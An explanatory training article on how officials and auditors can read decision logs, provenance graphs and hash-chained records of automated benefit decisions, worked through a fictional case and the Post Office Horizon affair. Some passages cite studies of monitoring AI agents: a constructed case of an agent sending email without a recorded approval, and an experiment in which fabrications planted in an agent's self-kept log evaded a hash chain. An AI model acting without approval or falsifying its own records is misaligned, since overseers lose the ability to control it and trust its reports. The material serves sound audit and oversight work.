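# Training public officials and auditors to oversee AI: reading decision records and checking automated rules

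## What is recorded, what is checked, and who does the checking

Public bodies in many countries use software to decide benefit claims, pick tax returns for inspection and sort visa applications. Some of this software uses machine learning, which derives decision rules from past data; the rest applies fixed rules written by a programmer. Legislators increasingly require such systems to keep records of how each decision was made, and software now performs some of the checks on whether a system complies with the law. Administrators, auditors and regulators oversee these systems by reading the records, comparing the software's rules with the law and acting when the two differ. Many of them trained in law, accounting or public administration and have never read code. There is fairly little research on what they need to know and how governments might teach it to them, and some past failures have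 been expensive.

### One benefit claim

The Digital Government Hub's *Implementing Benefits Eligibility + Enrollment Systems* (2025), which draws on interviews with 24 leaders in seven American states, describes how a claim for an income-tested benefit is usually processed. The claimant fills in an online form, and the system compares the answers with outside sources, such as the wage and employment database of the credit bureau Equifax. The rules engine, a program that contains the eligibility rules as code, then applies them to the claimant's data and produces an initial result. A caseworker reviews that result before it becomes final. The coded rules may be in a modern commercial product, an old mainframe program or an Excel sheet.

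Now suppose the state refuses the claim, the claimant appeals, and a reviewer opens the file six months later. The reviewer will need more than the refusal letter. The Commonwealth Ombudsman is Australia's federal complaints office, and its *Automated Decision Making Better Practice Guide* (2025) lists who made the decision, under what authority, and how among the things a reviewer needs to know. For the refused claim, that means knowing where the income figure came from and on what date, which version of the rules was in force, which section of the Act the decisive rule implements, and whether the caseworker looked into the case or just confirmed the result. The Ombudsman wants systems to keep and run old versions of the rules where agencies have to make backdated decisions.

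The person a record names as responsible for an automated decision may never have seen the claim. *Automated decision making* (2025), the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's guidance for officials who commission Australian federal bills, requires a provision that authorises automated decisions to nominate a person, by position or title, who carries ultimate responsibility. That person is usually a minister or the head of a department, and the computer's decision legally counts as theirs. The reviewer therefore needs further records to find the people who chose the data, wrote the rule and approved its release.

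*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) sets a stricter test. A reader who has only the record and the items it cites should be able to explain the outcome, tell how far anyone may rely on it, re-derive it (or see why nobody can) and challenge it. Brandes had in mind contested claims that require judgment, but the test also applies to the many benefit decisions that are simple arithmetic, because a claimant needs the numbers to challenge the calculation.

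### Records, logs and coded rules

Two kinds of records answer such questions, which Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025), in *Accountability Capture*, call records from a system and records about it. Records from the system are produced as it runs, and include the inputs, the results and the caseworker's clicks. Records about the system are the design papers, contracts, risk assessments, test results and staff manuals that people write around it. A reviewer who has only one kind is easy to mislead. For example, a staff manual may require caseworkers to examine every refusal, while the system's records show that one caseworker confirmed forty in a minute. The reviewer needs both to see that the caseworker broke the rule.

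*PROV-Overview* (Groth and Moreau, 2013), written for the web's standards body, defines provenance as information about the entities, activities and people involved in producing a piece of data, which a reader can use to judge how far to trust it. A *provenance record* of a benefit decision therefore covers the data, the software version, the rule and the people, as well as the links among them, such as which wage figure, from which source, went into which rule. A *log* is simpler. NIST, the US standards agency, defines it as a record of the events within an organisation's systems and networks. In practice, it is a time-ordered list that a system writes automatically as it runs, and reading one entry by entry is a separate skill.

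*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes logs from audit records. Programmers usually design logs to help other programmers during a breakdown. Log entries are often loose text, and nothing guarantees that the list is complete. An audit record is for someone reconstructing events long afterwards, perhaps with access to only part of the system, so it needs a fixed structure and a design that does not rely on individual programmers' diligence for completeness. Labelling log entries "compliance" therefore does not make them evidence. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) describe an audit trail that links technical events to the approvals and waivers that permitted them, because organisations tend to leave these scattered across configuration files and email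 threads, where an investigator struggles to put them in order.

Each entry in a *tamper-evident log* carries a cryptographic fingerprint, a short string that a program computes from the entry's content and usually the previous entry's fingerprint. If someone changes even one word of an old entry, its fingerprint no longer matches, and the chain is broken from that point on. *AuditWeave* (2026), a design for such a log, describes two limits. Whoever controls the storage could alter an entry and recompute the whole chain, unless the operator has given a recent fingerprint to an outside party. The fingerprints also don't show whether an entry was true when it was recorded.

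A log that nobody has altered can still be incomplete. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out that auditors cannot discover an unrecorded event from the log alone, so they need a second record from a different source. In their constructed example, a firm claims that a person approves every external email sent by its AI agent, a system that carries out chains of actions by itself. The agent's log contains a confirmation for one such email, but the separate server that issues permissions has no matching approval. If the server's record is complete, that email contradicts the claim. If a necessary record has been lost, their verdict is "undecidable", and the auditor names what is missing. A benefit auditor could similarly compare the decision log with the letters that the mailing system sent.

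A *coded rule*, also known as policy as code, is a legal or policy requirement written as software that a computer applies automatically. Governments mostly publish their rules only as text for human readers, so each department or firm has to interpret and code them for itself. *Cracking the Code* (2020), a primer from the OECD, an intergovernmental policy organisation, gives this as one reason for publishing an official machine-readable version. Mistakes can occur when rules are coded. In 2023 it emerged that systems in 29 American states had checked renewals of two public health insurance programmes, Medicaid and the Children's Health Insurance Program, by household when they should have checked each person. The Digital Government Hub reports that hundreds of thousands of children wrongly lost their cover, and that adults did too. Even an accurate log of those terminations would have shown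 only that the software applied its rule as it was coded.

*Technical assurance* is evidence from software or cryptography that a system ran as its records describe or met a stated rule. Examples are an unbroken chain of fingerprints and a pass from an automatic compliance check. Brandes distinguishes the form of a decision record from whether its answers are specific enough to use, whether they are true, and whether the decision was right. Generic software checks can verify only the form. To illustrate this, Brandes made 164 variants of three invented records, each with one planted defect, and ran a standard format check on them. The check rejected every variant that lacked a required field and passed all the others. It also passed a record whose claim, rule, scope, limits and route of challenge were blank.

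That experiment concerns one record format and cannot show how often real records are empty. Brandes examined 25 real statements of reasons that online platforms had filed in an EU database, and 18 had no free text explaining why the content fell under the rule. (A language model did the coding and Brandes checked it, so the figure is rough.) Records can also be falsified. Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 practitioners who build, manage or use algorithmic systems, and 23 reported that employees had tried to resist or evade the record-keeping. One described colleagues who made mass changes to data to meet their targets, then reversed them after the audit. The respondents came from an online panel and worked in many industries, so the 23% figure is not an estimate for government offices. The same tactic would work there just as well, though, and a fingerprint would not reveal that an entry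 was false when it was sealed.

### Following a decision, and making it reviewable

A benefit refusal usually involves more than one system. The wage figure may have passed from an employer to a payroll firm to a credit bureau before the state received it, and the result may be passed on to a housing office or a debt collector. *Decision Provenance* (Singh, Cobbe and Norval, 2018) proposes recording the inputs to a decision, the decision itself, its downstream effects and the organisations involved. The paper compares this to tracking goods through a supply chain. An auditor with this record can find the link in the chain where the trouble probably began and examine it closely.

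The choice of recording method limits what an auditor can find later. If programmers write the recording into each application, the record covers only what they thought to include. If the operating system records every flow of data, it misses less but produces extremely large and complex records. Neither method captures what an employee was thinking, which somebody has to write down by hand.

Singh and colleagues warned early that provenance data quickly grows complicated, and that non-technical users may lack the expertise to make sense of it and may not know the underlying systems. They mentioned charts, plain-language queries and comics as possible ways to present the data, but left the problem to later research.

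*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) draws its approach to accountability from English administrative law, under which courts review the decisions of public bodies. With a few exceptions, a court examines how the decision was made rather than whether the outcome was right. It checks whether the official considered all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant, avoided even the appearance of bias, and did not hand the decision over entirely to somebody else. A judge can check much of this in an automated system without understanding the model, by looking at which factors the designers selected, what data they trained the model on and what information the system used in the particular case.

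Their reviewability framework extends that approach to record-keeping. It divides an automated process into four stages (commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation) and twelve steps, from procurement to disclosure. At each step the organisation works out who might later demand an account, and from whom, and chooses its records accordingly. The records must be relevant to that relationship, accurate (correct, complete and representative), proportionate to the detail the reader needs, and comprehensible to that reader.

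An anxious regulator might forget that records must be proportionate, since asking for everything feels safest. Cobbe and colleagues argue that too much information can hide a process just as secrecy can, whether the organisation overloads its reader deliberately or through lack of thought. Current advice on AI agents favours recording more. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls on developers to log an agent's inputs, tool use, outputs and reasoning, including the plans it rejected. It also calls for interfaces that let users inspect what an agent did on their behalf. Even with such interfaces, an official with a caseload would face far more material than a benefit refusal under fixed rules produces.

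An organisation can meet the comprehensibility condition by simplifying its records or by training the people who read them. Cobbe and colleagues mostly put the burden on whoever produces the record. Both frameworks are conceptual, and neither team tested its records with a caseworker or an auditor. It is therefore unclear how far anyone can simplify a record before it stops being useful, and how much a reader would have to learn instead.

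### Who may look, and who may give orders

The *administrator*, the official who runs or supervises the service, is closest to the claimant. A caseworker can normally open the individual file, correct a wrong income figure and *override* the system (depart from its recommendation). The Ombudsman expects managers and policy staff to verify the coded rules and test them on cases with known answers. It also expects them to be able to switch off the affected parts when the law changes before the software does, and let trained officers decide by hand. All staff must be able to explain an automated decision or know where to send a claimant who asks. However, administrators often depend on an outside supplier and may not get an explanation without the right contract. Cobbe and colleagues cite an Australian applicant who could not find out how a system had calculated rental subsidies because the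 system was a third party's protected intellectual property.

The *internal auditor* works for the same body but outside the service, and typically reports to its head or its audit committee. Internal auditors can usually ask for anything the organisation holds, including logs and contracts. They issue recommendations, which management may decline. A *national audit office* is independent of the government it audits and reports to the legislature. In Britain, the National Audit Act 1983 gives the head of the office a right of access to the documents an examination reasonably requires, but no right to question the merits of policy objectives. Offices on this model cannot order a department to rewrite a rule or repay a claimant. They publish their findings, which legislators may take up. Audit courts such as France's can also fine officials for serious financial misconduct.

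A *regulator* enforces a particular law against everyone it covers, including public bodies, and has the strongest powers. According to Singh and colleagues, data protection authorities under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation can audit an organisation, order corrections, prohibit it from processing personal data, and impose fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater. Each member state decides how far its authority may fine public bodies, so an order to stop processing data may matter more to a benefits agency than a fine. The authority can halt a system that misuses personal data, but it does not rule on whether a claimant qualified. The EU AI Act adds logging duties and further regulators to enforce them.

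A caseworker is the person most likely to notice a wrong refusal but can correct only that one. The officials who could stop the whole system rarely deal with it, and mostly on paper. The Ombudsman warns that one error in an automated system can produce a very large number of invalid decisions. Someone therefore has to spot the pattern across individual cases and explain it, in words a non-programmer can follow, to someone with the authority to act.

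None of this is unique to AI. The British Post Office's Horizon accounting software and Robodebt, an Australian scheme for raising welfare debts, were ordinary rule-based software without AI, and the people who had to check them faced the same task. Even if the log is complete, its fingerprints match and the automatic checks pass, where can a safeguard still fail because of the people who must use it?

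## Reading one automated benefit decision, step by step

The following case is fictional. A woman receives an income-tested benefit of £412 a month and must renew her claim every March. Her employer cut her hours in December, and she reports her lower pay on the renewal form. On 3 March 2026 the benefits department suspends her payments. She appeals, and a reviewer opens the log of the decision, which has six entries.

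| No. | Time | Source | Entry | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:14:02 | Claims portal | Received renewal claim 4471 | 71 |
| 2 | 09:14:05 | Data service | Fetched income: £1,940 a month, average for September to November 2025 | 37 |
| 3 | 09:14:06 | Risk model, version 2.3 | Scored the claim 0.81 | 40 |
| 4 | 09:14:06 | Rules engine | Applied suspension rule, version 3 (threshold 0.80); proposed suspension | 60 |
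| 5 | 11:32:19 | Caseworker K's screen | K approved the proposal 9 seconds after opening the file; reason: blank | 29 |
| 6 | 11:32:20 | Payment system | Suspended payment of £412 a month | 15 |

The risk model is a machine-learning program that estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, how likely a claim is to contain an error. The rules engine compares that score with a fixed threshold. A reviewer with no technical training can see from the table that the software took four seconds to reach its proposal. The file then waited more than two hours for a caseworker, who had it open for nine seconds, and the payment stopped one second later.

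### The same decision as a graph

It is easy to guess which figure was used in which step when there are six entries, but not in a real log, where thousands of claims are interleaved. *PROV-DM* (2013), a specification from the web standards body W3C, defines terms for these links. An *entity* is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a form, a wage figure or a decision. An *activity* happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An *agent* bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent, and can be a person, an organisation or a running program. The relations between them have past-tense names because a provenance record describes what happened. Newcomers can start with W3C's *PROV Primer*, which explains the model through examples.

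The graph below shows the suspension in PROV terms. It starts with the result and goes back in time, and each line belongs to the one it branches from.

```
suspended payment (entity)
└─ wasGeneratedBy: stopping the payment (activity)
   ├─ wasAssociatedWith: payment system (agent)
   └─ used: approval (entity)
      └─ wasGeneratedBy: reviewing the proposal (activity)
         ├─ wasAssociatedWith: caseworker K (agent)
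         │  └─ actedOnBehalfOf: benefits department (agent)
         └─ used: proposal to suspend (entity)
            └─ wasGeneratedBy: applying the rule (activity)
               ├─ wasAssociatedWith: rules engine (agent),
               │  with the plan: suspension rule, version 3 (entity)
               └─ used: risk score 0.81 (entity)
                  └─ wasGeneratedBy: scoring the claim (activity)
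                     ├─ wasAssociatedWith: risk model 2.3 (agent)
                     ├─ used: renewal form 4471 (entity)
                     └─ used: income £1,940, Sept–Nov 2025 (entity)
                        └─ wasGeneratedBy: fetching income (activity)
                           └─ wasAssociatedWith: data service (agent)
```

The reviewer can now follow the suspension back to a wage figure without knowing anything about the software. The line about the department extends the graph beyond caseworker K because, under PROV, an agent that delegates a task keeps some responsibility for the outcome.

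In the graph, "used" means that the model received the income figure, not that the figure raised the score. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes some paint but never puts it on the canvas. The activity used the paint, but the picture does not derive from it. PROV has a separate relation for derivation, *wasDerivedFrom*, and whoever produces the record has to find out by some other means whether it holds.

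An entity's fixed aspects also need care. In W3C's example, a car in Boston and the same car after a drive to Cambridge may count as two entities. The woman's autumn and winter incomes are likewise two entities. If the system's designer had recorded a single entity called "claimant's income", the reviewer could not have seen which months it covered.

The rule appears in the graph as a *plan*, PROV's term for an entity that sets out the steps an agent intends to follow. Plans change, so a record can track their versions like those of any other entity. Here the plan is version 3, but the graph doesn't show whether that was the right version.

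Some departments now let a language model draft the summary a caseworker reads, which would require a more detailed graph. Moghaddam (2026), in *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs*, proposes linking every AI-written statement to the model version, the prompt version, the documents the model retrieved and any human edits. Software would reject any statement without admissible evidence unless the statement is labelled as an assumption for a person to approve. Moghaddam supports the design with worked examples rather than trials with auditors.

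### What fingerprints and signatures prove

The fingerprints in the log are simplified to two digits so that a reader can check them by hand. Multiplying the previous fingerprint by seven, adding the number in the new entry and keeping the last two digits gives the new fingerprint. Entry 1 has no previous fingerprint, so its calculation starts from zero. The numbers are the claim number, the income, the score and threshold in hundredths, the seconds and the monthly payment. For entry 4, the previous fingerprint is 40 and the threshold is 80, so 7 × 40 + 80 = 360 and the new fingerprint is 60.

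Suppose someone in the department changes the threshold in entry 4 from 80 to 85 to make the log look better. The sum is now 365, which leaves 65, but the log still shows a fingerprint of 60. If the forger changes that to 65, the fingerprint in entry 5 should be 64 instead of 29. The forger then has to rewrite every later fingerprint too, and the last one changes from 15 to 60. An auditor who wrote down "15" on the evening of 3 March would need only that number to detect the change.

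Real systems generally use a function such as SHA-256, which calculates a 64-character fingerprint from the whole text of the entry. In the toy example, someone could raise the payment to £512 without changing the last fingerprint. Nobody knows a practical way to do this with SHA-256. The verification program in the prototype by Ojewale and colleagues recalculates the whole chain and reports how many entries it checked and where it found the first mismatch. *AuditWeave*'s developer ran 500 random trials each of editing, reordering, deleting and inserting entries, and the check caught all 2,000 changes. This result follows from how a chain works, so the trials tested only whether the program implements the chain correctly. Checking a log of 100,000 entries took 1.2 seconds.

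A digital signature adds evidence about who vouched for an entry. The signer holds a secret key and publishes a matching public key. Software computes the signature from the secret key and the entry, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the entry. In practice, nobody can produce a valid signature without the secret key, so a valid signature proves that someone or something with access to the key signed exactly this text.

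*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes a system in which an AI agent must collect signed statements from independent sources before it may take a risky action. The paper also lists what the signatures do not settle. A valid signature does not show that a statement is true, and if a signing key leaks, every condition that depends on it becomes doubtful.

The reviewer also has to check whose key made the signature. If the department's server signs all six entries with one key, the signature on entry 5 is evidence about the server, not about caseworker K. If the signature was made with K's personal key, it is evidence that someone used that key. Zhao and colleagues list what an approver understood among the things that no record of an approval can establish.

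### Three faults in an intact log

All six entries pass the check. The reviewer then needs the register of rule versions, the benefit regulations and the staff manual, none of which are in the log.

According to the register, version 4 of the suspension rule took effect on 1 February 2026 and raised the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85. The engine was still running version 3 a month later. Under version 4, the woman's score of 0.81 would not have led to a suspension, so she should have kept her payments.

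The regulations count income from the three months before renewal, here December to February. The data service fetched September to November, before her employer cut her hours. The higher figure contradicts her form, and that may be why the model gave her a high score. The reviewer cannot tell unless somebody reruns version 2.3 of the model with the right months, and the new score could be higher or lower. In Salfeld-Nebgen's design, each signed fact carries an expiry date and the identifier of the one request it belongs to. With a short enough expiry, an autumn wage figure would have failed the check in March.

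The manual requires a caseworker who approves a suspension to give a reason, and K left the field blank. The nine-second approval is weaker evidence of a careless review than it looks, because K may have studied the case earlier in another system or discussed it with a colleague, and the log would not record either. The reviewer should ask K about the approval and then check K's others, since several hundred nine-second approvals would be hard to explain if K was reading the files.

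The log accurately records what happened. The engine did apply 0.80, the data service did fetch the autumn figures, and K did approve in nine seconds. The decision was still wrong, but only someone who knows the rules and the manual can see that.

The faults also differ in scope. K's blank field may concern one caseworker. The outdated version affects everyone who scored between 0.80 and 0.85 since 1 February, so the reviewer should ask for a list of all those claims. Otherwise, if the appeal succeeds, the department will repay this woman but keep suspending other people under the outdated version.

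### Events that nobody wrote down

In a variation of this case, the woman rang the department at 10:05 that morning and explained that her hours had gone down. The call handler promised to make a note but forgot. The chain is still intact even though it has no entry for the call.

Zhao and colleagues want a second record because of cases like this, and they prove that no check of the log alone can replace it. Applied to this case, their argument compares a morning when the woman rang with one when she didn't. The log is identical in both, so a check that reads only the log must give the same result each time. If the question is whether the department recorded everything she told it, either "yes" or "no" would be wrong for one of the mornings, so the only sound answer is "undecidable". More signatures and more copies of the fingerprints don't help, because they cover the same entries.

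Zhao's team reports an experiment in which Dai and colleagues planted 28 omissions and fabrications in a log that the software running an AI agent kept about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, but a second log, kept outside that software, flagged all 28.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a logging system for AI agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. The chain check in *PerceptFence* (2026), a privacy filter for AI assistants that can see a user's screen, accepts an empty log or one whose end is missing. The constructed log has the same weakness. If someone deletes entry 6, the last entry, the five remaining fingerprints still match one another. The reviewer should therefore get the number of entries or the last fingerprint from somebody outside the department and compare it with what the verification program reports.

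How often the department hands over a fingerprint matters too. Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, assume that a logging server may turn dishonest at some unknown moment. Their method protects events logged before that moment, but protecting later ones requires someone to keep auditing the server, and yearly audits leave a long gap between checks.

Here the second record is the telephone system's own list of calls. Looking in the log for each call on the list uncovers calls that nobody entered, which financial auditors call a test of completeness. Looking on the list for each call in the log uncovers notes of calls that never took place, which they call a test of occurrence. One unrecorded call is enough to refute a department's claim that it notes every call, but confirming the claim takes a complete telephone list and a match in the log for every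 call on it.

### Testing the rule

The reviewer has also asked for the code of the suspension rule. Version 3, lightly simplified, is short:

```
# Suspension rule, version 3
threshold = 0.80
score = claim.get("score", 1.00)    # if there is no score, use 1.00

if score >= threshold:
    propose("suspend")
else:
    propose("continue payment")
```

The third line looks up the claim's score and substitutes 1.00 if the file has none. The symbol ">=" means "greater than or equal to". The rule in force, also invented for this example, reads: "Payment is suspended where the risk score is above 0.85. Where there is no score, a caseworker decides." The reviewer can choose test cases without knowing how to program. The useful ones are claims with scores at and next to each threshold, and a claim with no score.

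| Score on file | Version 3 | Version 3 with the threshold changed to 0.85 | Rule in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.79 | continue | continue | continue |
| 0.80 | suspend | continue | continue |
| 0.81 | suspend | continue | continue |
| 0.85 | suspend | suspend | continue |
| 0.86 | suspend | suspend | suspend |
| none | suspend | suspend | caseworker decides |

The third column is included because a hurried department would change only the number. That would correct the woman's case but leave two errors. A claimant at exactly 0.85 would still lose the payment, because the code uses "greater than or equal to" where the text uses "above". A claimant with no score would also still lose it. A score of 0.8504 appears as 0.85 in a log rounded to two decimals, so a reviewer who sees a suspension at 0.85 should ask for the unrounded figure before reporting an error.

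Missing data comes up in real audits too. *OntoKG-EQ* (Nasir, Saeed and colleagues, 2026) recalculated which English health care providers met a 92% waiting-time threshold in August 2026. Of the 532 providers with data, 91 were at or above 92% and 441 were below it. One more provider on the official list had no usable figures, so the team recorded it as "unavailable". Code that replaced the missing figure with a zero would have wrongly counted that provider as a 442nd failure.

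What a program does when no rule applies can matter more than any threshold. In *Brain API*, Chernov (2026) built software that checks requests against written policies and tested it on cloud computing rules, which allow anything they do not forbid. When Chernov moved on to access rules, which forbid anything they do not permit, it turned out that the software would have allowed any request that no rule expressly banned. The first tests could not have revealed this because all the rules in them allowed requests by default.

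Salfeld-Nebgen's system refuses any action whose conditions it cannot confirm. For a benefit, the effect of this default depends on which action needs confirming. When evidence is missing, payments continue if the department must justify a suspension, but stop if the claimant must justify each payment. In version 3, a programmer made this legal choice by writing 1.00.

Exceptions are another good place to look. In Chernov's first run, the software agreed with the published answers in 37 of 42 cases, and all five disagreements concerned exemptions. The software could not test whether the item that broke the rule was the same one that had the exemption. A benefit rule that spares people in hospital could fail in the same way if the code checks the household instead of the person. Chernov reports that inspection had not revealed the defect. It was found because other people had written the test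 cases and expected answers, so an auditor has good reason not to rely on the supplier's own tests.

A check can also pass because it never ran on anything. In *Ontological Knowledge Blocks*, Sharma and Kunkel (2026) turn legal duties into automatic tests on PROV records, with people deciding what the law requires and software applying the tests. They warn that a test can silently fail to match the records it should cover. If the test looks for records labelled "decision" but the benefit system labels them "determination", the test examines nothing and reports no violations. Sharma and Kunkel made their test records by hand and do not claim to have covered every way of failing. An auditor who gets a clean report should therefore ask how many records the test examined and run it on a record with a known fault.

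These steps are for a rule that can be reduced to a number. Comparing code with a statute is harder when the law needs interpreting, as in Robodebt and French housing benefit.

### How many records to read

A program can search the whole log for version 3 in seconds, but a person has to read files to judge whether a caseworker's reason makes sense. How many files they need to read depends on how common the faults are and how sure the auditor wants to be of finding at least one.

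If 5% of records are faulty, a randomly chosen record is sound with probability 0.95, and *n* randomly chosen records are all sound with probability 0.95ⁿ. That probability is just above 5% for 58 records and just below 5% for 59, so an auditor who checks 59 records has a 95% chance of seeing at least one fault. In general, if a share *p* of records is faulty, the auditor needs the smallest *n* for which (1 − *p*)ⁿ is at most 0.05, which is approximately 3 divided by *p*.

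| Share of faulty records | Records to read | Time at 20 minutes each | Records needed if the reader misses one fault in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | about 20 hours | 74 |
| 1% | 299 | about 100 hours | 373 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 1,000 hours | 3,744 |

A hundred hours is nearly three weeks of full-time work for one person, and it gives a good chance of seeing one example. The last column shows why the calculation should include training. A reader who overlooks one fault in five needs about a quarter more files to reach the same assurance. No sample size makes up for overlooking every fault of a certain kind, such as a wrong income period.

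The figures apply only if the auditor picks records at random from a large number. In a batch of only 1,000 files with ten faulty ones, checking about 260 would be enough. If the department picks the files, the arithmetic does not apply. If all 299 sampled records are sound, the auditor can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below 1%, but in a service with 200,000 renewals a year that could still mean almost 2,000 wrong decisions. A sample from the log also contains only what somebody logged, so to look for forgotten phone calls, the auditor has to draw the sample from the telephone list.

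### What is known about records and their readers

There is more research on producing records than on reading them. The survey by Chappidi and colleagues is the broadest source on existing records. Of the 100 practitioners surveyed, 87 worked in organisations that automatically recorded information about their systems, and 47 said some records were still kept by hand, most often notes on the system's design and updates.

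Sixteen per cent of the organisations had found faults in their records, such as missing details, irrelevant material and inconsistencies that nobody could reconcile. An auditor cannot use this figure in the sampling formula because it is a share of organisations, not of records. It may well be too low, because only 11% had ever had an outside query or challenge about their records, and people who seldom have to defend their records have few occasions to discover faults in them. The records were also mainly for internal use, with 74% of organisations keeping them to monitor or improve the system's performance, which is a different task from answering a claimant's appeal.

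The reasons staff evaded record-keeping matter for training. One respondent explained that colleagues without much technical skill tended to avoid parts of the process, which training might fix. Training would not stop the employees who reversed their mass changes once the audit was over. But if the log records every edit, it preserves both the change and its reversal, and an auditor can search for mass edits shortly before and after earlier audits. If the log holds only the values the system used on the day, it will contain only the doctored figures.

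Whether a record can answer an auditor's questions is something Chernov tried to measure. The test used six questions about ten decisions:

- Did the system admit the request?
- Which service handled it?
- What else did the system consider?
- Why did it reject each alternative?
- Was there an acceptable alternative?
- Can a reader re-derive the decision from the record?

An ordinary log from the kind of software that approves or rejects requests contained the answers to two of the six questions, the first and the fourth. Chernov's fuller decision record contained the answers to all six. This is weak evidence for benefit offices, because the decisions concerned settings for cloud software and Chernov devised both the questions and the fuller record. The ordinary log also could not list alternatives, because that software receives one proposal at a time. The test measured what the records contain,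 but no people took part, so it does not show how much an auditor would learn from them.

The questions are still useful on the constructed log. The system clearly suspended the payment. The reviewer can re-derive entry 4, because 0.81 is above 0.80, but not entry 3, because the log does not include everything the model used. The log also does not record what else K could have done, such as asking for a payslip before stopping the money, which a claimant's lawyer would probably ask about first.

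Few studies test human readers, and none found so far measures whether officials spot errors. *Empirical Insights into Analytic Provenance Summarization* (Esmaeili, Suarez and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which participants received the recorded history of someone else's data analysis, from a fictional intelligence investigation, and summarised it on note cards. The aim was to learn which details people keep and where they divide the work into stages, so the study did not score accuracy. According to the paper's review of earlier work, raw interaction logs are often too dense to read easily. In one experiment it covers, by Block and colleagues, analysts who saw a summary of what a colleague had already covered worked more efficiently, while a full history of the colleague's actions often added mental load and slowed them down. It is unknown whether a benefits reviewer would react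 in the same way, and a summary might leave out details such as the outdated version number.

One alternative is to turn the record into ordinary sentences. In *A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design*, Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues (2022) converted application logs into PROV records and generated explanations from them. They developed two scenarios, a refused credit card and the allocation of school places, with a credit rating agency and a local education authority. They used fixed sentence patterns instead of a generative model because legally required explanations must not contain invented statements. Development took as little as two hours per sentence. The paper measures development time and leaves evaluation by readers to a separate phase of the method.

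For the constructed case, such a sentence might be "We suspended your payment because your risk score of 0.81 was above the limit of 0.80." It is clear and matches the log, though the limit is out of date. Plain language makes the record easier to read, but the reader still has to know the correct limit to spot the error.

Nasir and colleagues came closest to testing auditors directly. In July 2026 they showed 17 volunteers the results of financial queries with and without the supporting evidence. The volunteers rated the versions with evidence as more trustworthy and more complete, but they always saw the bare result first, which may explain part of the difference. Ratings of trust are also a poor guide to what an auditor needs, because a display could make people more confident even when the result is wrong.

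The team then designed a better experiment. Each participant would judge 12 cases. The evidence would support four of them, contradict four and be insufficient for the other four. Two displays would present the same facts in different arrangements, and the order would vary between participants. The team would measure how often participants decided correctly, how often they identified the correct sources and how long they took. The materials and analysis software are ready, but the team had recruited nobody by November 2026. A government could run a similar experiment with its own files to test whether its auditors can read decision records, using a set in which a third of the files lack the evidence needed for a verdict.

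### Who needs which skill

Working through the constructed case required very little programming but a good deal of knowledge about the benefit. The table divides the work among the administrator, the auditor and a technical specialist, such as a software engineer or data scientist. This division is based on what each step required, and no study has tested it.

| Task | Knowledge it needs | Who needs it |
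|---|---|---|
| Read the log and retell what happened | Meaning of each field; what a blank or an odd time may indicate | Administrator and auditor |
| Trace a result back to its data | Entities, activities and agents in PROV; the difference between "used" and "derived from" | Auditor; administrator in simple cases |
| Check the income period and rule version | The regulations; the register of versions and their start dates | Administrator and auditor |
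| Interpret an integrity check | What a fingerprint covers; who holds a copy outside the department | Auditor |
| Run the integrity check and verify signatures | Verification software; who controls each key and whether one has leaked | Specialist |
| Look for events missing from the log | Which other systems hold a record; comparison in both directions | Auditor, with a specialist to extract the data |
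| Choose test cases for a coded rule | The legal text; boundary values, missing data, exceptions and defaults | Auditor and administrator |
| Run the tests and correct the code | The programming language and the system's test environment | Specialist |
| Run the model again with correct data | The model version, its inputs and how to reproduce the original run | Specialist |
| Judge a human approval | The staff manual; normal handling times; what K could have done instead | Administrator's manager and auditor |
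| Decide how many files to read | Random selection and the sampling formula | Auditor |
| Find everyone the same fault affected, and get it stopped | How to specify a search of the whole log; who has the power to suspend the rule | Administrator and auditor, with a specialist to run the search |

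## The Post Office Horizon case: audit logs that were misread

British post offices have kept their accounts in a system called Horizon since 2000. It handles about six million transactions a day, but its calculations are essentially arithmetic, so it is not AI. The case matters to people who will oversee AI because the Post Office prosecuted branch managers based on Horizon's records, and Post Office investigators worked from a summary that could name the wrong author of an entry.

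Subpostmasters run local branches under contract to the Post Office. Every four or five weeks, the cash and stock in a branch have to match the totals Horizon has calculated, and the Post Office expected subpostmasters to cover any shortfall. ICL, which Fujitsu later absorbed, built the original system, and an online version replaced it in 2010. More than 500 subpostmasters sued. Fraser (2019), the High Court judge in their case, found in *Judgment (No.6) “Horizon Issues”* that bugs in both versions could cause false shortfalls. He concluded that the first version was not robust and that the second's robustness was questionable, although both sides' experts thought the version in use by 2019 was relatively robust.

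### The audit store and its extracts

Horizon recorded everything that happened at each counter, down to the keystrokes, in an archive called the audit store. The store accepted each item once, and people could read it any number of times but were not supposed to be able to change it. According to Fraser's account of the audit data, this protected the data's integrity. Write-once storage is meant to prevent changes, whereas the fingerprints in the benefit log only reveal them.

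On the first version of Horizon, Fujitsu's support staff could insert transactions into a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster knowing. Fujitsu's witnesses denied this in their first statements and accepted it only shortly before the trial, after Richard Roll, a former employee, described doing it.

Post Office staff could not open the store, so they sent requests to Fujitsu, which returned spreadsheets of the branch's transactions and system events. These extracts were called ARQ data (short for "audit record query"), and prosecutors used them in court. The contract covered a limited number of requests, and Fujitsu charged hundreds of pounds for each extra one.

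For everyday disputes, the Post Office used its own management information system, Credence. The accountants Ernst & Young reported in 2011 that several users could redesign Credence reports, including some that might serve as audit evidence, without a documented request, test or approval. Credence's clock differed from Fujitsu's by an hour. At the trial, two Post Office witnesses contradicted each other about whether Credence recorded keystrokes.

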